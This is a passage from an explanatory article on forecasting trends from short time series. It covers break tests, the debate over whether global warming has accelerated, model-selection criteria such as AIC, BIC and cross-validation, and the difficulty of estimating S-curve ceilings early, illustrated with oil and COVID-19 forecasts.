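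A higher threshold lowers the test's power, and some versions can also miss large breaks. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a survey, describes simulations with autocorrelated noise in which one version's power to detect a shift in the average could fall to zero as the shift grew. That version estimates the noise as if there were no break, so it counts a large break as noise.

A significant break also does not show that anything happened on the estimated date. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves that if growth accelerates smoothly, a break test on enough data will reject a constant slope and report a break. Gradual and sudden bends are very hard to tell apart in a short sample, so the date needs support from other evidence.

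Testing repeatedly as new data arrive is another form of search. Vera-Valdés refitted temperature trends for 432 end dates, one for each month from 1990 to 2025. Acceleration in NASA's record first became significant in March 2016 without a correction for repeated testing, and in September 2023 with one. Someone who retests a trend every year and stops at the first significant bend, without a correction, makes the same mistake on a smaller scale.

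### Records and uneven spacing

Histories of technology often list only the best result so far, such as the fastest computer or the highest test score. This can make a straight trend look curved. The first observation is always a record, so its average error is zero. Later observations become records partly because noise pushed them up. If the trend rises by 0.5σ per step, a second observation that sets a record lies on average 0.4σ above the trend. This excess grows over the next few records and then levels off, so the series climbs too fast at first and then seems to slow down.

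A growing number of competitors can create the opposite bend. On average, a single result lies on the trend, while the best of ten results with independent noise lies 1.5σ above it. If one product appears each year for five years and ten appear each year after that, the yearly best will jump above the old line even though the average product has stayed on it.

Records can also hide a slowdown. If progress stops for two years, no new records are added, and a line fitted to the existing ones doesn't show the stall. Fitting all the observations avoids these problems, or the analyst can at least record the best value at regular dates, whether or not it has changed. A run of records is not evidence of acceleration either. In most datasets, 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a global temperature record, the first time that had happened three years running. A steady rise with ordinary noise was enough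 to explain the streak, and Rahmstorf and colleagues found no change in trend after 1980.

Uneven spacing gives a few points much more influence. Suppose the nine observations still cover eight years, but one comes at the start, one halfway through and seven in the last two years. The two early observations then carry 56% of the information about curvature, compared with 30% when the spacing is even, so an error in either can create a bend or conceal one. Plotting releases in order instead of by date is worse, because it makes a series appear to slow down when releases become more frequent.

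### Has global warming accelerated?

Most of these checks come up in the debate over global temperatures. Researchers applied nearly the same test to nearly the same data and reached opposite conclusions. The planet has warmed by about 0.2 °C per decade since the 1970s, and 2023 and 2024 were the hottest years on record.

Beaulieu and colleagues analysed four yearly temperature records up to 2023 without removing natural fluctuations. They fitted connected straight lines with AR(1) noise and chose the number of breaks with BIC, a score that penalises each extra parameter. They found a break around 1970 in every record and none after it. In the HadCRUT data, the best candidate for a later break was 2012, with warming of 0.19 °C per decade before and 0.29 °C after. Its t-ratio was 1.53, below the threshold of 3.11. The later rate would have needed to be 0.39 °C per decade to reach that threshold.

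They stated that failing to detect acceleration did not rule it out. With only nine years of data after it, a break in 2015 would have been detectable only if the warming rate had risen by at least 133%. For a break in 2010, the required rise was 84% with data to 2024, and would fall to 39% with data to 2040.

*Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026) repeated the test on five records extended to 2024. With unadjusted temperatures, the result again fell short of 95% confidence, so the two teams agree about the raw data. Foster and Rahmstorf then estimated how much El Niño (a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific), volcanic eruptions and variations in the sun contributed to each month's temperature. They smoothed the record over about 20 years, regressed the deviations on measurements of the three influences, subtracted the fitted effects and repeated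 these steps until the result stopped changing.

In the adjusted data, the breakpoint test found a change in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five records. A quadratic test with a richer noise model, ARMA(1,1), found acceleration with over 98% confidence. With 2023 and 2024 left out as an end-point check, the break still had 95% confidence in the records of NASA and the US weather agency NOAA, but not in the other three.

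The conclusions differ mainly because the adjustment reduces σ, which makes smaller changes in slope detectable. The raw data were marginal for detecting acceleration. By the formula for $I_n$, a quadratic test on 54 yearly observations with noise of 0.097 °C (Beaulieu and colleagues' estimate) reaches 80% power only if the warming rate rises by about 0.035 °C per decade every decade, even when the noise is independent. Vera-Valdés's quadratic estimates of that rise for 1970–2025 range from 0.027 to 0.039 °C per decade every decade.

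The adjustment also attracted the main criticism. Robert Lund, a co-author of the 2024 paper, told Live Science (*The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*) that an analysis that includes factors such as El Niño has to account for the uncertainty they add, and that Foster and Rahmstorf had not done so. The climate scientist Nathan Lenssen (2026) made the same point in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, though he judged the methods generally sound. Triacca and Pasini objected to the noise model because they found leftover seasonal patterns in the monthly residuals. They reanalysed the same adjusted series with a model that allowed for these patterns and again found breaks in 2013 or 2014, significant at the 1% level in all five series. This supports the finding against the objection to the noise model, but not against Lund's, since they took the adjusted data as given.

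Putting the natural influences and the trend into a single model partly answers Lund's objection, because uncertainty about the El Niño effect then widens the margin of error on the trend. Vera-Valdés did this for El Niño and the sun, with data to 2025, and found significant acceleration in all five records. After he corrected for repeated testing, the acceleration was still significant in only three of the five, and in none of them before 2022. Without the controls for El Niño and the sun, it was not significant in any record. The result therefore also depends on the dataset and on where the sample ends.

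Hausfather's update shows most clearly how close the question is. On raw data through 2025, Foster and Rahmstorf's test gives a p-value of 0.06 for the average of six records. When the same model also accounts for El Niño, volcanoes and the sun, the p-value falls below 0.001. But the El Niño index may be a poor measure of El Niño's effect on global temperature, and no statistical model can rule that out. Reschenhofer (2026), in *Remarks on the acceleration of global warming and the imminent breach*, concluded that warming is accelerating but remained unsure how much such controls help.

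Evidence from outside the temperature series also favours a real bend. Hausfather points out that the air holds much less planet-cooling aerosol pollution than it did twenty years ago, while greenhouse gas emissions remain close to their peak, which should speed up warming. In the climate models that Lenssen examined, the average trend rises from 0.18 °C per decade in 2000–2012 to 0.30 °C in 2013–2025, although the individual simulations overlap widely. Together with the adjusted data, this makes some acceleration likely, but it is less clear whether it will last. In *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study* (Tandon, 2026), Beaulieu says that the agreement across five datasets is reassuring but that the acceleration "may prove temporary".

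The size of the bend is much less certain than its existence. Foster and Rahmstorf's quadratic gives a current rate of 0.25 to 0.29 °C per decade, depending on the record, and their broken line gives 0.34 to 0.42 °C. They regard the two estimates as incompatible and prefer the broken line because it agrees better with straight lines fitted to moving ten-year windows. When Vera-Valdés estimated the shape of the bend as well as its strength, the standard errors grew several times larger. He could reject a constant rate with both of the fixed shapes he tested, a quadratic and a gentler curve proportional to $t \log t$, but the two curves differ by about 0.2 °C when extended to 2050.

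## Which selection criteria can be trusted with ten data points?

A curvature test compares a straight line with one alternative. Forecasters usually have several candidates, and some pairs, such as a logistic and a parabola, are not special cases of each other, so the ordinary test does not apply. Analysts therefore score each candidate and compare the results. The table lists the usual methods, where $n$ is the number of observations, $K$ is the number of estimated parameters, and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood, the probability density that the fitted model gives to the observed data.

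| Method | Formula or procedure | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | $-2\ln\hat{L} + 2K$ | Which fitted curve would best predict a fresh sample from the same process, over the same dates? |
| AICc | $\text{AIC} + \frac{2K(K+1)}{n-K-1}$ | The same, with a correction for small samples |
| BIC | $-2\ln\hat{L} + K\ln n$ | Which family is most probable, if all were equally probable beforehand? |
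| Bayes factor | $\frac{p(y \mid M_1)}{p(y \mid M_2)}$, where $p(y \mid M) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$ | How far should the data shift the odds between two families? |
| Leave-one-out | Remove one observation, fit the rest, predict the missing one; repeat for each observation | How well does the family fill a gap in the series? |
| Expanding window | Fit the first few observations, predict the one $h$ steps later, add an observation, repeat | How well would the family have forecast this series $h$ steps ahead? |

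For AIC, AICc and BIC, lower is better, and only differences between candidates are meaningful. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, explain the penalty in AIC. A curve is fitted partly to the noise in its sample, so its log-likelihood overstates how well it would predict new data. Hirotugu Akaike showed that in large samples the overstatement is about $K$. Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc unless $n/K$ exceeds about 40, which for a quadratic means more than about 160 observations.

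### The nine observations again

With normally distributed noise and least-squares fitting, $-2\ln\hat{L}$ equals $n\ln(\text{RSS}/n)$ plus a constant, where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. The noise variance counts as a parameter, so $K$ is 3 for a line and 4 for a quadratic. The quadratic always has the smaller RSS. With nine data points, it gets the better score only if $9\ln(\text{RSS}_\text{line}/\text{RSS}_\text{quad})$ exceeds the difference between the two penalties.

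With nine points, AIC penalizes the quadratic by 2 more than the line, so it selects the quadratic only if the residual sum of squares (RSS) falls by more than $1 - e^{-2/9}$, or 20%. Under BIC the difference in penalties is $\ln 9 = 2.20$, which raises the required fall to 22%. AICc adds $2 \cdot 3 \cdot 4/5 = 4.8$ to the line's AIC penalty and $2 \cdot 4 \cdot 5/4 = 10$ to the quadratic's. The difference becomes $2 + 10 - 4.8 = 7.2$, and the required fall is $1 - e^{-7.2/9}$, or 55%.

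A 5% F-test, which for one extra parameter is the t-test of the previous section squared, uses

$$F = \frac{\text{RSS}_\text{line} - \text{RSS}_\text{quad}}{\text{RSS}_\text{quad}/6}$$

The 6 comes from subtracting the quadratic's three coefficients from the nine observations. $F$ has to exceed 5.99, so the quadratic's RSS must be no more than about half the line's.

| Rule | Fall in RSS needed, 9 observations | Fall needed, 20 observations | False bends in straight trends, 9 observations |
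|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 20% | 10% | 27% |
| BIC | 22% | 14% | 25% |
| 5% F-test | 50% | 21% | 5% |
| AICc | 55% | 15% | 3.5% |

The last column shows how often each rule picks the quadratic when the true trend is straight and the noise is independent. *Model Selection in Time Series Analysis* (2018) gives 15.7% as the large-sample probability that AIC or AICc will include one particular unnecessary variable. With nine observations, AIC makes this error nearly twice as often, and AICc less than a quarter as often. BIC is hardly stricter than AIC at this sample size, despite its reputation for strictness, because its penalty per parameter is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, compared with 2 for AIC.

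AICc therefore gives the best protection against false bends, but it also misses real ones. When the true curvature is two standard errors, AICc picks the quadratic in 32% of samples and AIC picks it in 78%. The next table gives the typical forecast error at $t = 8$, in units of σ, from always using the curve each rule selects.

| True curvature, in standard errors | AIC | BIC | 5% F-test | AICc |
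|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 6.5 |

No rule is best for every size of bend. When the bend is one standard error, always using the line and always using the quadratic both give an error of 3.4σ. All four rules do worse because noise affects which curve they choose. Averaging the line and quadratic forecasts beats all four rules at one and at two standard errors. AICc is a reasonable default if strong bends are rare in similar series, and AIC if they are common, but you can't tell which is the case from the nine observations.

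AICc also assumes that the forecaster has to estimate σ from the residuals. Maier (2013), in *Information criteria for deciding between normal regression models*, found that physical scientists had often misapplied it to data that came with error bars, where AIC is correct. With σ known, AIC selects the quadratic over the straight line when the quadratic lowers RSS by more than 2σ², which happens in 16% of trends that are actually straight. This exception does not apply to most short trends, because their error bars cover measurement error but not other sources of scatter, such as recessions or mild winters.

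### What the penalties leave out

The penalty matters only when the candidates have different numbers of parameters. A line, an exponential and the simplest hyperbola all have $K = 3$. A quadratic, a logistic and a Gompertz all have $K = 4$. Within each group, AIC, AICc and BIC all rank the curves by RSS, lowest first.

In the census example from the first section, Pearl and Reed's logistic missed the thirteen counts by half as much as the parabola, so its RSS was about a quarter as large and its AIC was lower by about $13\ln 4 = 18$. By Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb, a model has substantial support if its AIC is within 2 of the lowest, considerably less if it is 4 to 7 higher, and essentially none if it is more than 10 higher. The parabola therefore had essentially no support, yet it forecast the 2000 census far better than the logistic did.

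The scores correctly identified the logistic as the better curve for 1790 to 1910. *Model Selection in Time Series Analysis* states that AIC and its corrected versions aim at the best predictions "in the domain of the original sample", which for a trend means the years already observed.

The scores in these calculations also assume independent noise. Autocorrelated noise makes all four rules, not only the F-test, pick the quadratic too often.

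### Leave-one-out scores

Cross-validation replaces the penalty with a test on data not used in the fit. The leave-one-out method omits each observation in turn, fits the model to the rest, and predicts the omitted value. The score is the sum of the squared prediction errors, or of the log probability densities the model assigned to the omitted values. Linear least squares needs no refitting, because each prediction error equals the ordinary residual divided by $1 - h_i$, where $h_i$ is the weight of observation $i$ in its own fitted value. For the first and last of the nine observations, $h_i$ is 0.38 with a line and 0.66 with a quadratic.

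*Facts and fallacies of the AIC*, a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, notes that in large samples, choosing a model by AIC amounts to choosing by leave-one-out error for unordered data and by one-step forecast error for time series. This is one reason Hyndman likes AIC for forecasting. But forecasting several steps ahead is a different task. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) places these tasks on a scale where filling in a missing value is interpolation, a one-step forecast is further from it, and a two-step forecast is further still.

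When each of the nine observations is deleted in turn, seven deletions leave a gap with data on both sides, and the other two require a forecast of only one step. If the trend is straight, the typical leave-one-out error is 1.14σ for the line and 1.30σ for the quadratic, so the unnecessary curvature term appears to raise the error by only 13%. For a new observation at $t = 8$, the errors are 1.48σ and 3.58σ. Leave-one-out ranks the two curves correctly on average, but it greatly understates how much worse the quadratic is at forecasting that far ahead.

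Leave-one-out cross-validation is too optimistic about forecasts because it uses later observations to predict earlier ones, as Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019) explain in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*. *When LOO and other cross-validation approaches are valid* (2018) adds that the method assumes future inputs will resemble those already observed. A trend violates this assumption because its input is the date, and every future date falls outside the observed range.

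Leave-one-out scores are also noisy. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, found that these scores are unreliable when there are few observations, when the candidates make similar predictions, and when outliers violate the noise model. A short trend usually meets the first two conditions. The usual standard error of the difference between two scores is also often too small, because each observation helps to predict all the others and so the errors are not independent.

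In *Cross-validation FAQ*, Vehtari (2020) treats a difference of less than 4 in the log score as small. With nine observations and normal noise, a difference of 4 would require one curve's squared errors to be about 59% smaller than the other's, and few pairs of plausible curves differ that much.

### Expanding-window cross-validation

An expanding window imitates real forecasting, because each forecast uses only earlier data. In his section of *Forecasting* (2020), Christoph Bergmeir presents it as an improvement on holding back one block at the end of the series, which uses the data poorly. Some authors call the method rolling-origin evaluation, and others, including Bürkner and colleagues, call it leave-future-out.

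It works poorly on a short series because it produces very few forecasts. If the first fit uses five of the nine observations, it produces four one-step forecasts but only one forecast four steps ahead, which is the distance from the last observation to $t = 8$. If the first fit needed at least ten observations, the minimum that Bürkner and colleagues give as an example, there would be no forecasts.

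The analyst learns little from that single four-step forecast. If the trend is straight, the quadratic comes closer than the line in 14% of samples. If the true curvature is three standard errors, the quadratic's forecast at $t = 8$ is nearly three times as accurate as the line's, yet the quadratic comes closer in the four-step check in only 46% of samples. A quadratic fitted to five points is so erratic that the check mostly measures how badly five points estimate curvature, but the analyst needs to know how well nine points estimate it.

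A longer series gives more forecasts, but they overlap. With 20 observations, a first fit to eight and a horizon of four steps, there are nine forecasts, but observations 9 to 20 cover only three separate four-step periods. If shocks are permanent, as when a recession lowers output for good, each four-step error contains four shocks and neighbouring forecasts share three of them, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.75. If the noise is instead independent around a fixed trend, neighbouring errors are still correlated because the fits share most of their data. For quadratics fitted to the first eight and first nine observations, the correlation is about 0.6.

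Nine wins out of nine may therefore reflect one favourable stretch of history. The Diebold–Mariano test, the standard test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, has to allow for the correlation between neighbouring errors, and its result can depend on how many of them the analyst treats as related. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) provides software that plots how the result changes with this setting.

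Holding data back also wastes information. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* proves that some out-of-sample tests are equivalent to testing simple hypotheses about a model's parameters, which conventional tests could do with greater power. Snyder and Ord (2009), in *Exponential Smoothing and the Akaike Information Criterion*, report that AIC worked slightly better, on average, than validation on withheld data for choosing among exponential smoothing methods. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, warn that the theoretical results favouring cross-validation for time series apply to large samples and don't account for how much its accuracy varies in small ones.

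An expanding-window test is still worth running on ten points to catch gross failures, such as a curve family that would have forecast negative costs or a tenfold jump from the first six observations. But a small difference in average error between two families is no reason to prefer either.

Choosing the best of many scores is a form of overfitting, because the winning curve may score best partly because it happened to fit the noise. Vehtari considers this bias small for a few candidates and potentially serious for many. It is therefore a greater concern when comparing eight curves, as the research group Epoch AI did for AI progress, than when choosing between a line and a quadratic.

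### The same data and the same scale

All these comparisons require the candidates to predict the same observations. For example, Hyndsight warns that the AICs of a model of yearly changes and a model of levels are not comparable, because the model of changes has one fewer observation. Software packages may also drop different constants from the formula, so it is safest to calculate every score with the same code.

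The candidates must also predict the observations on the same scale. An analyst who fits a line to raw values and an exponential to logarithms gets two sums of squares in different units. Consider nine yearly values:

$$12,\ 18,\ 32,\ 38,\ 52,\ 58,\ 72,\ 78,\ 92$$

In one example, nine data points rise by about 10 a year, with noise of about 2. A straight line fitted to them has an RSS of 35.6, so its AIC is $9\ln(35.6/9) + 6 = 18.4$. An exponential, fitted as a straight line through the logarithms, has an RSS of 0.261, and the same formula gives −25.9. AIC seems to favour the exponential by 44 points, though the exponential fits the data badly.

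The likelihood of the logarithms is a density per unit of $\ln y$, and it has to become a density per unit of $y$. Because the derivative of $\ln y$ is $1/y$, the density of each observation needs an extra factor of $1/y$, as *Comparing additive and multiplicative regressions using AIC in R* shows by writing out the normal and log-normal formulas. This factor is the Jacobian correction. In the AIC it becomes an extra term:

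$$\text{AIC}_{y} = \text{AIC}_{\ln y} + 2\sum_i \ln y_i$$

| | Line fitted to raw values | Exponential fitted to logs |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, each on its own scale | 35.6 | 0.261 |
| AIC without the correction | 18.4 | −25.9 |
| Correction | 0 | 67.3 |
| Comparable AIC | 18.4 | 41.4 |

After the correction the line wins by 23 points. Both models have three parameters, so the margin is the same under AICc and BIC.

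The uncorrected comparison depends on the choice of units. If the analyst records the same values in thousands, the line's AIC drops by 124 to −106 while the exponential's uncorrected AIC stays at −25.9, so the line seems to win by 80 points. With the correction, the margin is 23 points in any units. A comment in the code of *to transform or not to transform* (2020) marks the uncorrected comparison as "misleading! don't do this".

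The rule applies to METR's line, fitted to the logarithms of AI time horizons, and to the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to the horizons themselves. Cross-validation also requires the analyst to convert every forecast to one scale before scoring it.

### Bayes factors, priors and ties

A Bayes factor compares families by their average likelihood over all the parameter values each one allows, weighted by a prior, which is a probability distribution for the parameters before seeing the data. A flexible family spreads its prior over many curves, most of which fit badly, and this lowers its average likelihood without a separate penalty for flexibility. BIC is a large-sample approximation that doesn't require choosing a prior for the parameters.

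With nine observations the prior matters a great deal. Suppose σ is known, the estimated curvature is $z$ standard errors from zero, and the prior for the true curvature is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of $r$ standard errors. If both families have the same flat prior for height and slope, the Bayes factor in favour of the quadratic is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{r^2}{1+r^2}\right)$$

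Take $z = 2$. With $r = 1$ the data favour the quadratic by 1.9 to 1. With $r = 10$ they favour the line by 1.4 to 1, and with $r = 100$ by 14 to 1. The prior with $r = 100$, which an analyst might choose to be neutral, is absurdly wide. If σ is 0.1 on a log scale, the annual growth rate under that prior would typically change by about 9 over the eight years of data, for instance from 0.2 to 9.2. The Bayes factor then rejects the quadratic mostly because the prior allows such large changes.

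To get the odds between the families, the analyst multiplies the Bayes factor by the prior odds, which can be based on experience with similar series. Suppose ten of forty comparable technologies had trends that bent about as much as $r = 1$ describes. The prior odds for the quadratic are then 1 to 3, and a Bayes factor of 1.9 gives it a probability of 39%. If thirty of the forty had bent, the same Bayes factor would give 85%.

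Advocates of BIC and AIC have argued for decades about which prior is reasonable. Burnham and Anderson hold that every model is an approximation, so the aim should be to find the model that predicts best at the current sample size rather than the true model. They show that AIC is as Bayesian as BIC, with a prior that gives more weight to larger models as data accumulate. In their simulations, based on body measurements of 252 men, AICc's mean squared prediction error was 2.5 times BIC's when only one of thirteen variables mattered, but 26% smaller than BIC's when all thirteen mattered to varying degrees. They think that real data usually resemble the second case.

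*Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* (2006) argues on Bayesian grounds that AIC's implicit prior can favour complex models so heavily that simple ones get almost no weight. The paper recommends BIC with prior odds that the analyst chooses openly.

The choice between AIC and BIC matters less with nine observations than with hundreds. In Burnham and Anderson's formula, each extra parameter multiplies a model's prior weight by $\sqrt{n}/e$, which is 5.8 for 252 observations but only 1.1 for nine, so the two criteria nearly agree. The small-sample correction in AICc matters far more. Relative to BIC, using AICc on nine observations is equivalent to starting with odds of 12 to 1 in favour of the line. A forecaster who has seen many similar series bend should not accept those odds merely because AICc is the recommended formula.

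Burnham and Anderson also write that an analysis cannot rest on "just the numbers", and that the candidate models should come from knowledge of the subject. *Model Selection*, a chapter by a philosopher of science, argues that simplicity is not evidence in itself, and that appeals to it stand in for background facts. On this view, a straight line is preferable to a quadratic when there is reason to think the causes of growth are steady.

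Such reasons decide most ties. If an exponential and a logistic fit the share of households that own a device with nearly the same score, the 100% limit rules out the exponential as a long-range forecast. But you can know the right kind of curve and still get its parameters wrong. Pearl and Reed were right that US population growth would slow, but the ceiling they estimated was far too low.

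## Can the levelling-off of an S-curve be forecast before it happens?

An S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate early because a logistic starts out almost the same as an exponential, which has no ceiling at all. If $u = Ce^{kt}$ is the exponential it starts as and $L$ is its ceiling, the logistic is

$$y = \frac{u}{1 + u/L}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{y}{u} = \frac{1}{1+u/L} = 1 - \frac{y}{L}$$

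The curve is 1% below the exponential at 1% of its ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and 50% below at the inflection point, halfway up.

Even these gaps overstate what a forecaster can see, because the forecaster has to fit the exponential to the data, and a slightly lower slope absorbs most of the gap. The table covers nine equally spaced observations, as in the earlier example, of a logistic that doubles at every step while far below its ceiling. The third column gives the largest noise at which the quadratic test, on a log scale, detects the bend at least 80% of the time. The last column is for 10% noise and a forecaster who knows the curve is logistic.

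| Share of ceiling at last observation | Gap below original exponential | Largest noise at which the test usually finds the bend | Standard error of the fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.5% | a factor of 6 |
| 20% | 20% | 3% | a factor of 2.3 |
| 30% | 30% | 5% | a factor of 1.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 9% | a factor of 1.3 |
| 70% | 70% | 15% | a factor of 1.2 |

With 10% noise, the test usually does not detect the bend until the curve has passed its inflection point. Slower growth makes the bend harder to detect. If the quantity doubles only every four steps, the 1.5% in the first row becomes 0.4%. The factor of 6 is rough, and in practice it means the data cannot rule out a curve with no ceiling.

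### Early data and the ceiling

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if perfect data would determine it. The logistic's ceiling is identifiable because three exact measurements determine all three of the curve's parameters. For example, values of 2.70, 5.26 and 10.00 at equal intervals imply a ceiling of about 100. But if the middle value is 1% too high, the implied ceiling is 58, and if it is 1% too low, about 500. If it is 2% too low, no logistic passes through the three points.

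Biologists also have trouble estimating a growth curve's ceiling from early data. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found an extremely wide confidence region for a logistic's ceiling when the data covered only the early and middle stages of growth. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) tested growth models on 22 simulated observations from the first five days and concluded that these were enough to identify the growth rate but not the maximum size.

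Sandberg and colleagues make a more general argument, which does not depend on noise. They write the growth law of any S-curve as

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,H(y)\,y$$

where $H$ is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. In the logistic, $H = 1 - y/L$. Early data show the growth rate $k$ clearly, but they only cover levels at which $H$ is close to 1. The ceiling depends on how $H$ behaves at levels that nobody has observed yet.

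In their example, $H$ is the smaller of 1 and $2 - 2y/L$, so growth is exactly exponential up to half the ceiling and then slows. They draw four such curves, with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and all four are identical until they reach 0.25. Even infinitely many perfect measurements below that level could not distinguish them. A forecaster who fits a logistic to those measurements can estimate the ceiling only by assuming that damping starts at once and grows in proportion to the level.

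Real populations can behave like this artificial example. The first buyers of a new product may differ from later buyers, so early sales need not contain any information about the later ones. Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics, each in a population where a tenth of the people differed from the rest in immunity and incubation period. Immunity among the other nine tenths differed greatly between the two populations, yet the case counts matched for about 18 days and then diverged widely.

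### What simulated fits show

The same paper tested the best case, in which the forecaster knows that the curve is logistic. The true curve had a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and its inflection point at time 0. The paper used Bayesian updating to estimate the ceiling from five points, at times −5 to −1, with noise of standard deviation 0.05. Over 500 repeats, the estimates averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When the true growth rate was supplied, they averaged 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

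The experiment is weak evidence for the conclusion that knowing the growth rate helps. With the growth rate known, the average estimate moved closer to the truth but the spread widened, so a single estimate was typically off by about 0.19, compared with 0.18 without it. The prior also allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, all equally likely, so its average was 1, exactly the right answer, before any data came in. A real forecaster, who might have to consider ceilings a hundred times the present level, would do much worse.

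In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook used the same curve and noise without a prior. He planned 1,000 runs with 16 points each. The fitting software stopped with an error when the data ended at time −2, where the curve is at 12% of its ceiling, and again when they ended at the inflection point. One bad sample would be enough to stop it, so the errors do not mean that every fit failed. With data up to time 2, where the curve is at 88% of its ceiling, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With data up to time 3, at 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18. More points narrowed the range but did not prevent the failures.

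The most optimistic result comes from Debecker and Modis (1994), who made about 35,000 fits to simulated data in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the error in the ceiling will be less than 20%, with 90% confidence. With nine points, the 90% range in the table above is roughly 0.6 to 1.6 times the true ceiling, so the rule needs several times as many observations.

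The rule is also hard to apply, because a forecaster has to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half of the curve. And the simulated data came from logistic curves, so the 20% doesn't include the risk that the real curve is of another kind.

The risk of choosing the wrong S-curve is large. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, collected 29 models recommended in the literature for forecasting technologies and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. When they simulated data from known models, they could not reliably identify the right model from measures of fit, though identifying its class was easier. Combined forecasts tended to be more accurate than those from individual models, much as the average of the line and the quadratic was for moderate bends.

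### Two biases

Sandberg and colleagues report that logistic fits to early data tend to place the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Each error implies the other, because a logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. In their simulated epidemic, the inflection point came around day 20. Until then, the fitted inflection date moved forward with the date of the forecast.

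Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, describes the same bias after 22 years of fitting such curves. He writes that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. This may be partly because, as in the three-point example, noise that bends the points downward produces a plausible ceiling nearby, while noise that bends them upward produces an enormous ceiling or none, and a forecaster is likely to discard that second kind of fit as a failure.

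A fitted inflection point at the present date should be treated with suspicion, including in S-curves fitted to AI time horizons. One reason is that a true inflection at that date would be something of a coincidence, because a logistic takes only two of its early doubling times to climb from one third of its ceiling to two thirds.

Modis's remedy is to fit the curve several times with different weights on the data and keep the highest ceiling, which usually comes from weighting recent points heavily. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, which he considered within the expected error. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow unusually quickly.

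Epidemics that governments stopped abruptly are an exception of that kind. Tátrai and Várallyay (2020), in *COVID-19 epidemic outcome predictions based on logistic fitting*, refitted an S-curve to each Chinese province's case counts day by day. Around the tenth day, the fitted ceilings were usually 10 to 50 times the final number of cases, but they fell to about the right level over the next 10 to 20 days. Their curve starts as a power law rather than an exponential, which may also have affected the early fits.

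### Oil

In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert modelled the total amount of oil extracted as an S-curve, so that yearly production would rise to a peak and then fall. He forecast that American production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. American production did peak in 1970 and declined for decades, until shale drilling raised it above the 1970 record in 2018.

Sandberg and colleagues plot the many forecasts of an imminent peak in world oil production that followed Hubbert's, but production kept rising past them. The forecasters had decades of data and a sound reason to expect a ceiling, since the amount of oil in the ground is finite. But the amount worth extracting depends on prices and technology, so the ceiling moved.

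### COVID-19

Forecasters fitted many S-curves to COVID-19 cases in the first months of 2020. *Prediction of number of cases expected and estimation of the final size* (GaneshKumar, Soman and colleagues, 2020) fitted a logistic curve to India's confirmed cases, which stood at 499 on 23 March. Least squares gave a final total of 72,766 cases, while minimising absolute errors on the same data gave 111,185. The forecast peak was 18 April. India had passed ten million cases by the end of the year.

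The fit could not have worked. By the formula $1 - y/L$, a logistic with either ceiling is less than 1% below an exponential at 499 cases, a difference too small to detect when the fitted curve had missed some of the previous week's counts by 13% to 23%.

Tátrai and Várallyay concluded from data on the Chinese provinces that a fit becomes reliable once the fitted ceiling is less than three times the current count. On data up to 27 March, the fits for the United States and Brazil both passed this test. The US fit had a ceiling of 272,177 cases and a midpoint on 28 March, and the Brazilian fit had a ceiling of 5,288 cases. But the United States had a million confirmed cases before the end of April, and Brazil had more than seven million by the end of the year. The test relies on the fitted ceiling, which early fits tend to put at about twice the current level, so a biased fit passes easily.

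Waiting for more data did not always help. Sandberg and colleagues cite a peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 that forecast a peak in late October and 14.12 million infections worldwide. The eventual number was at least ten times higher.

In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) argue that an epidemic's peak cannot be forecast precisely. Using a model of the Spanish epidemic that included the lockdown, and data up to 29 March, they estimated only a 26% chance that cases would peak under the measures then in force. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the forecast was not necessarily wrong.

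Their model also shows why a visible bend is weak evidence of a ceiling. Even a lockdown too weak to stop the epidemic bends the curve, because growth changes from a fast exponential to a slower one. When fitted to complete, noise-free simulated data from an epidemic that the lockdown would not control, the model still gave a 3% chance that the lockdown would control it.

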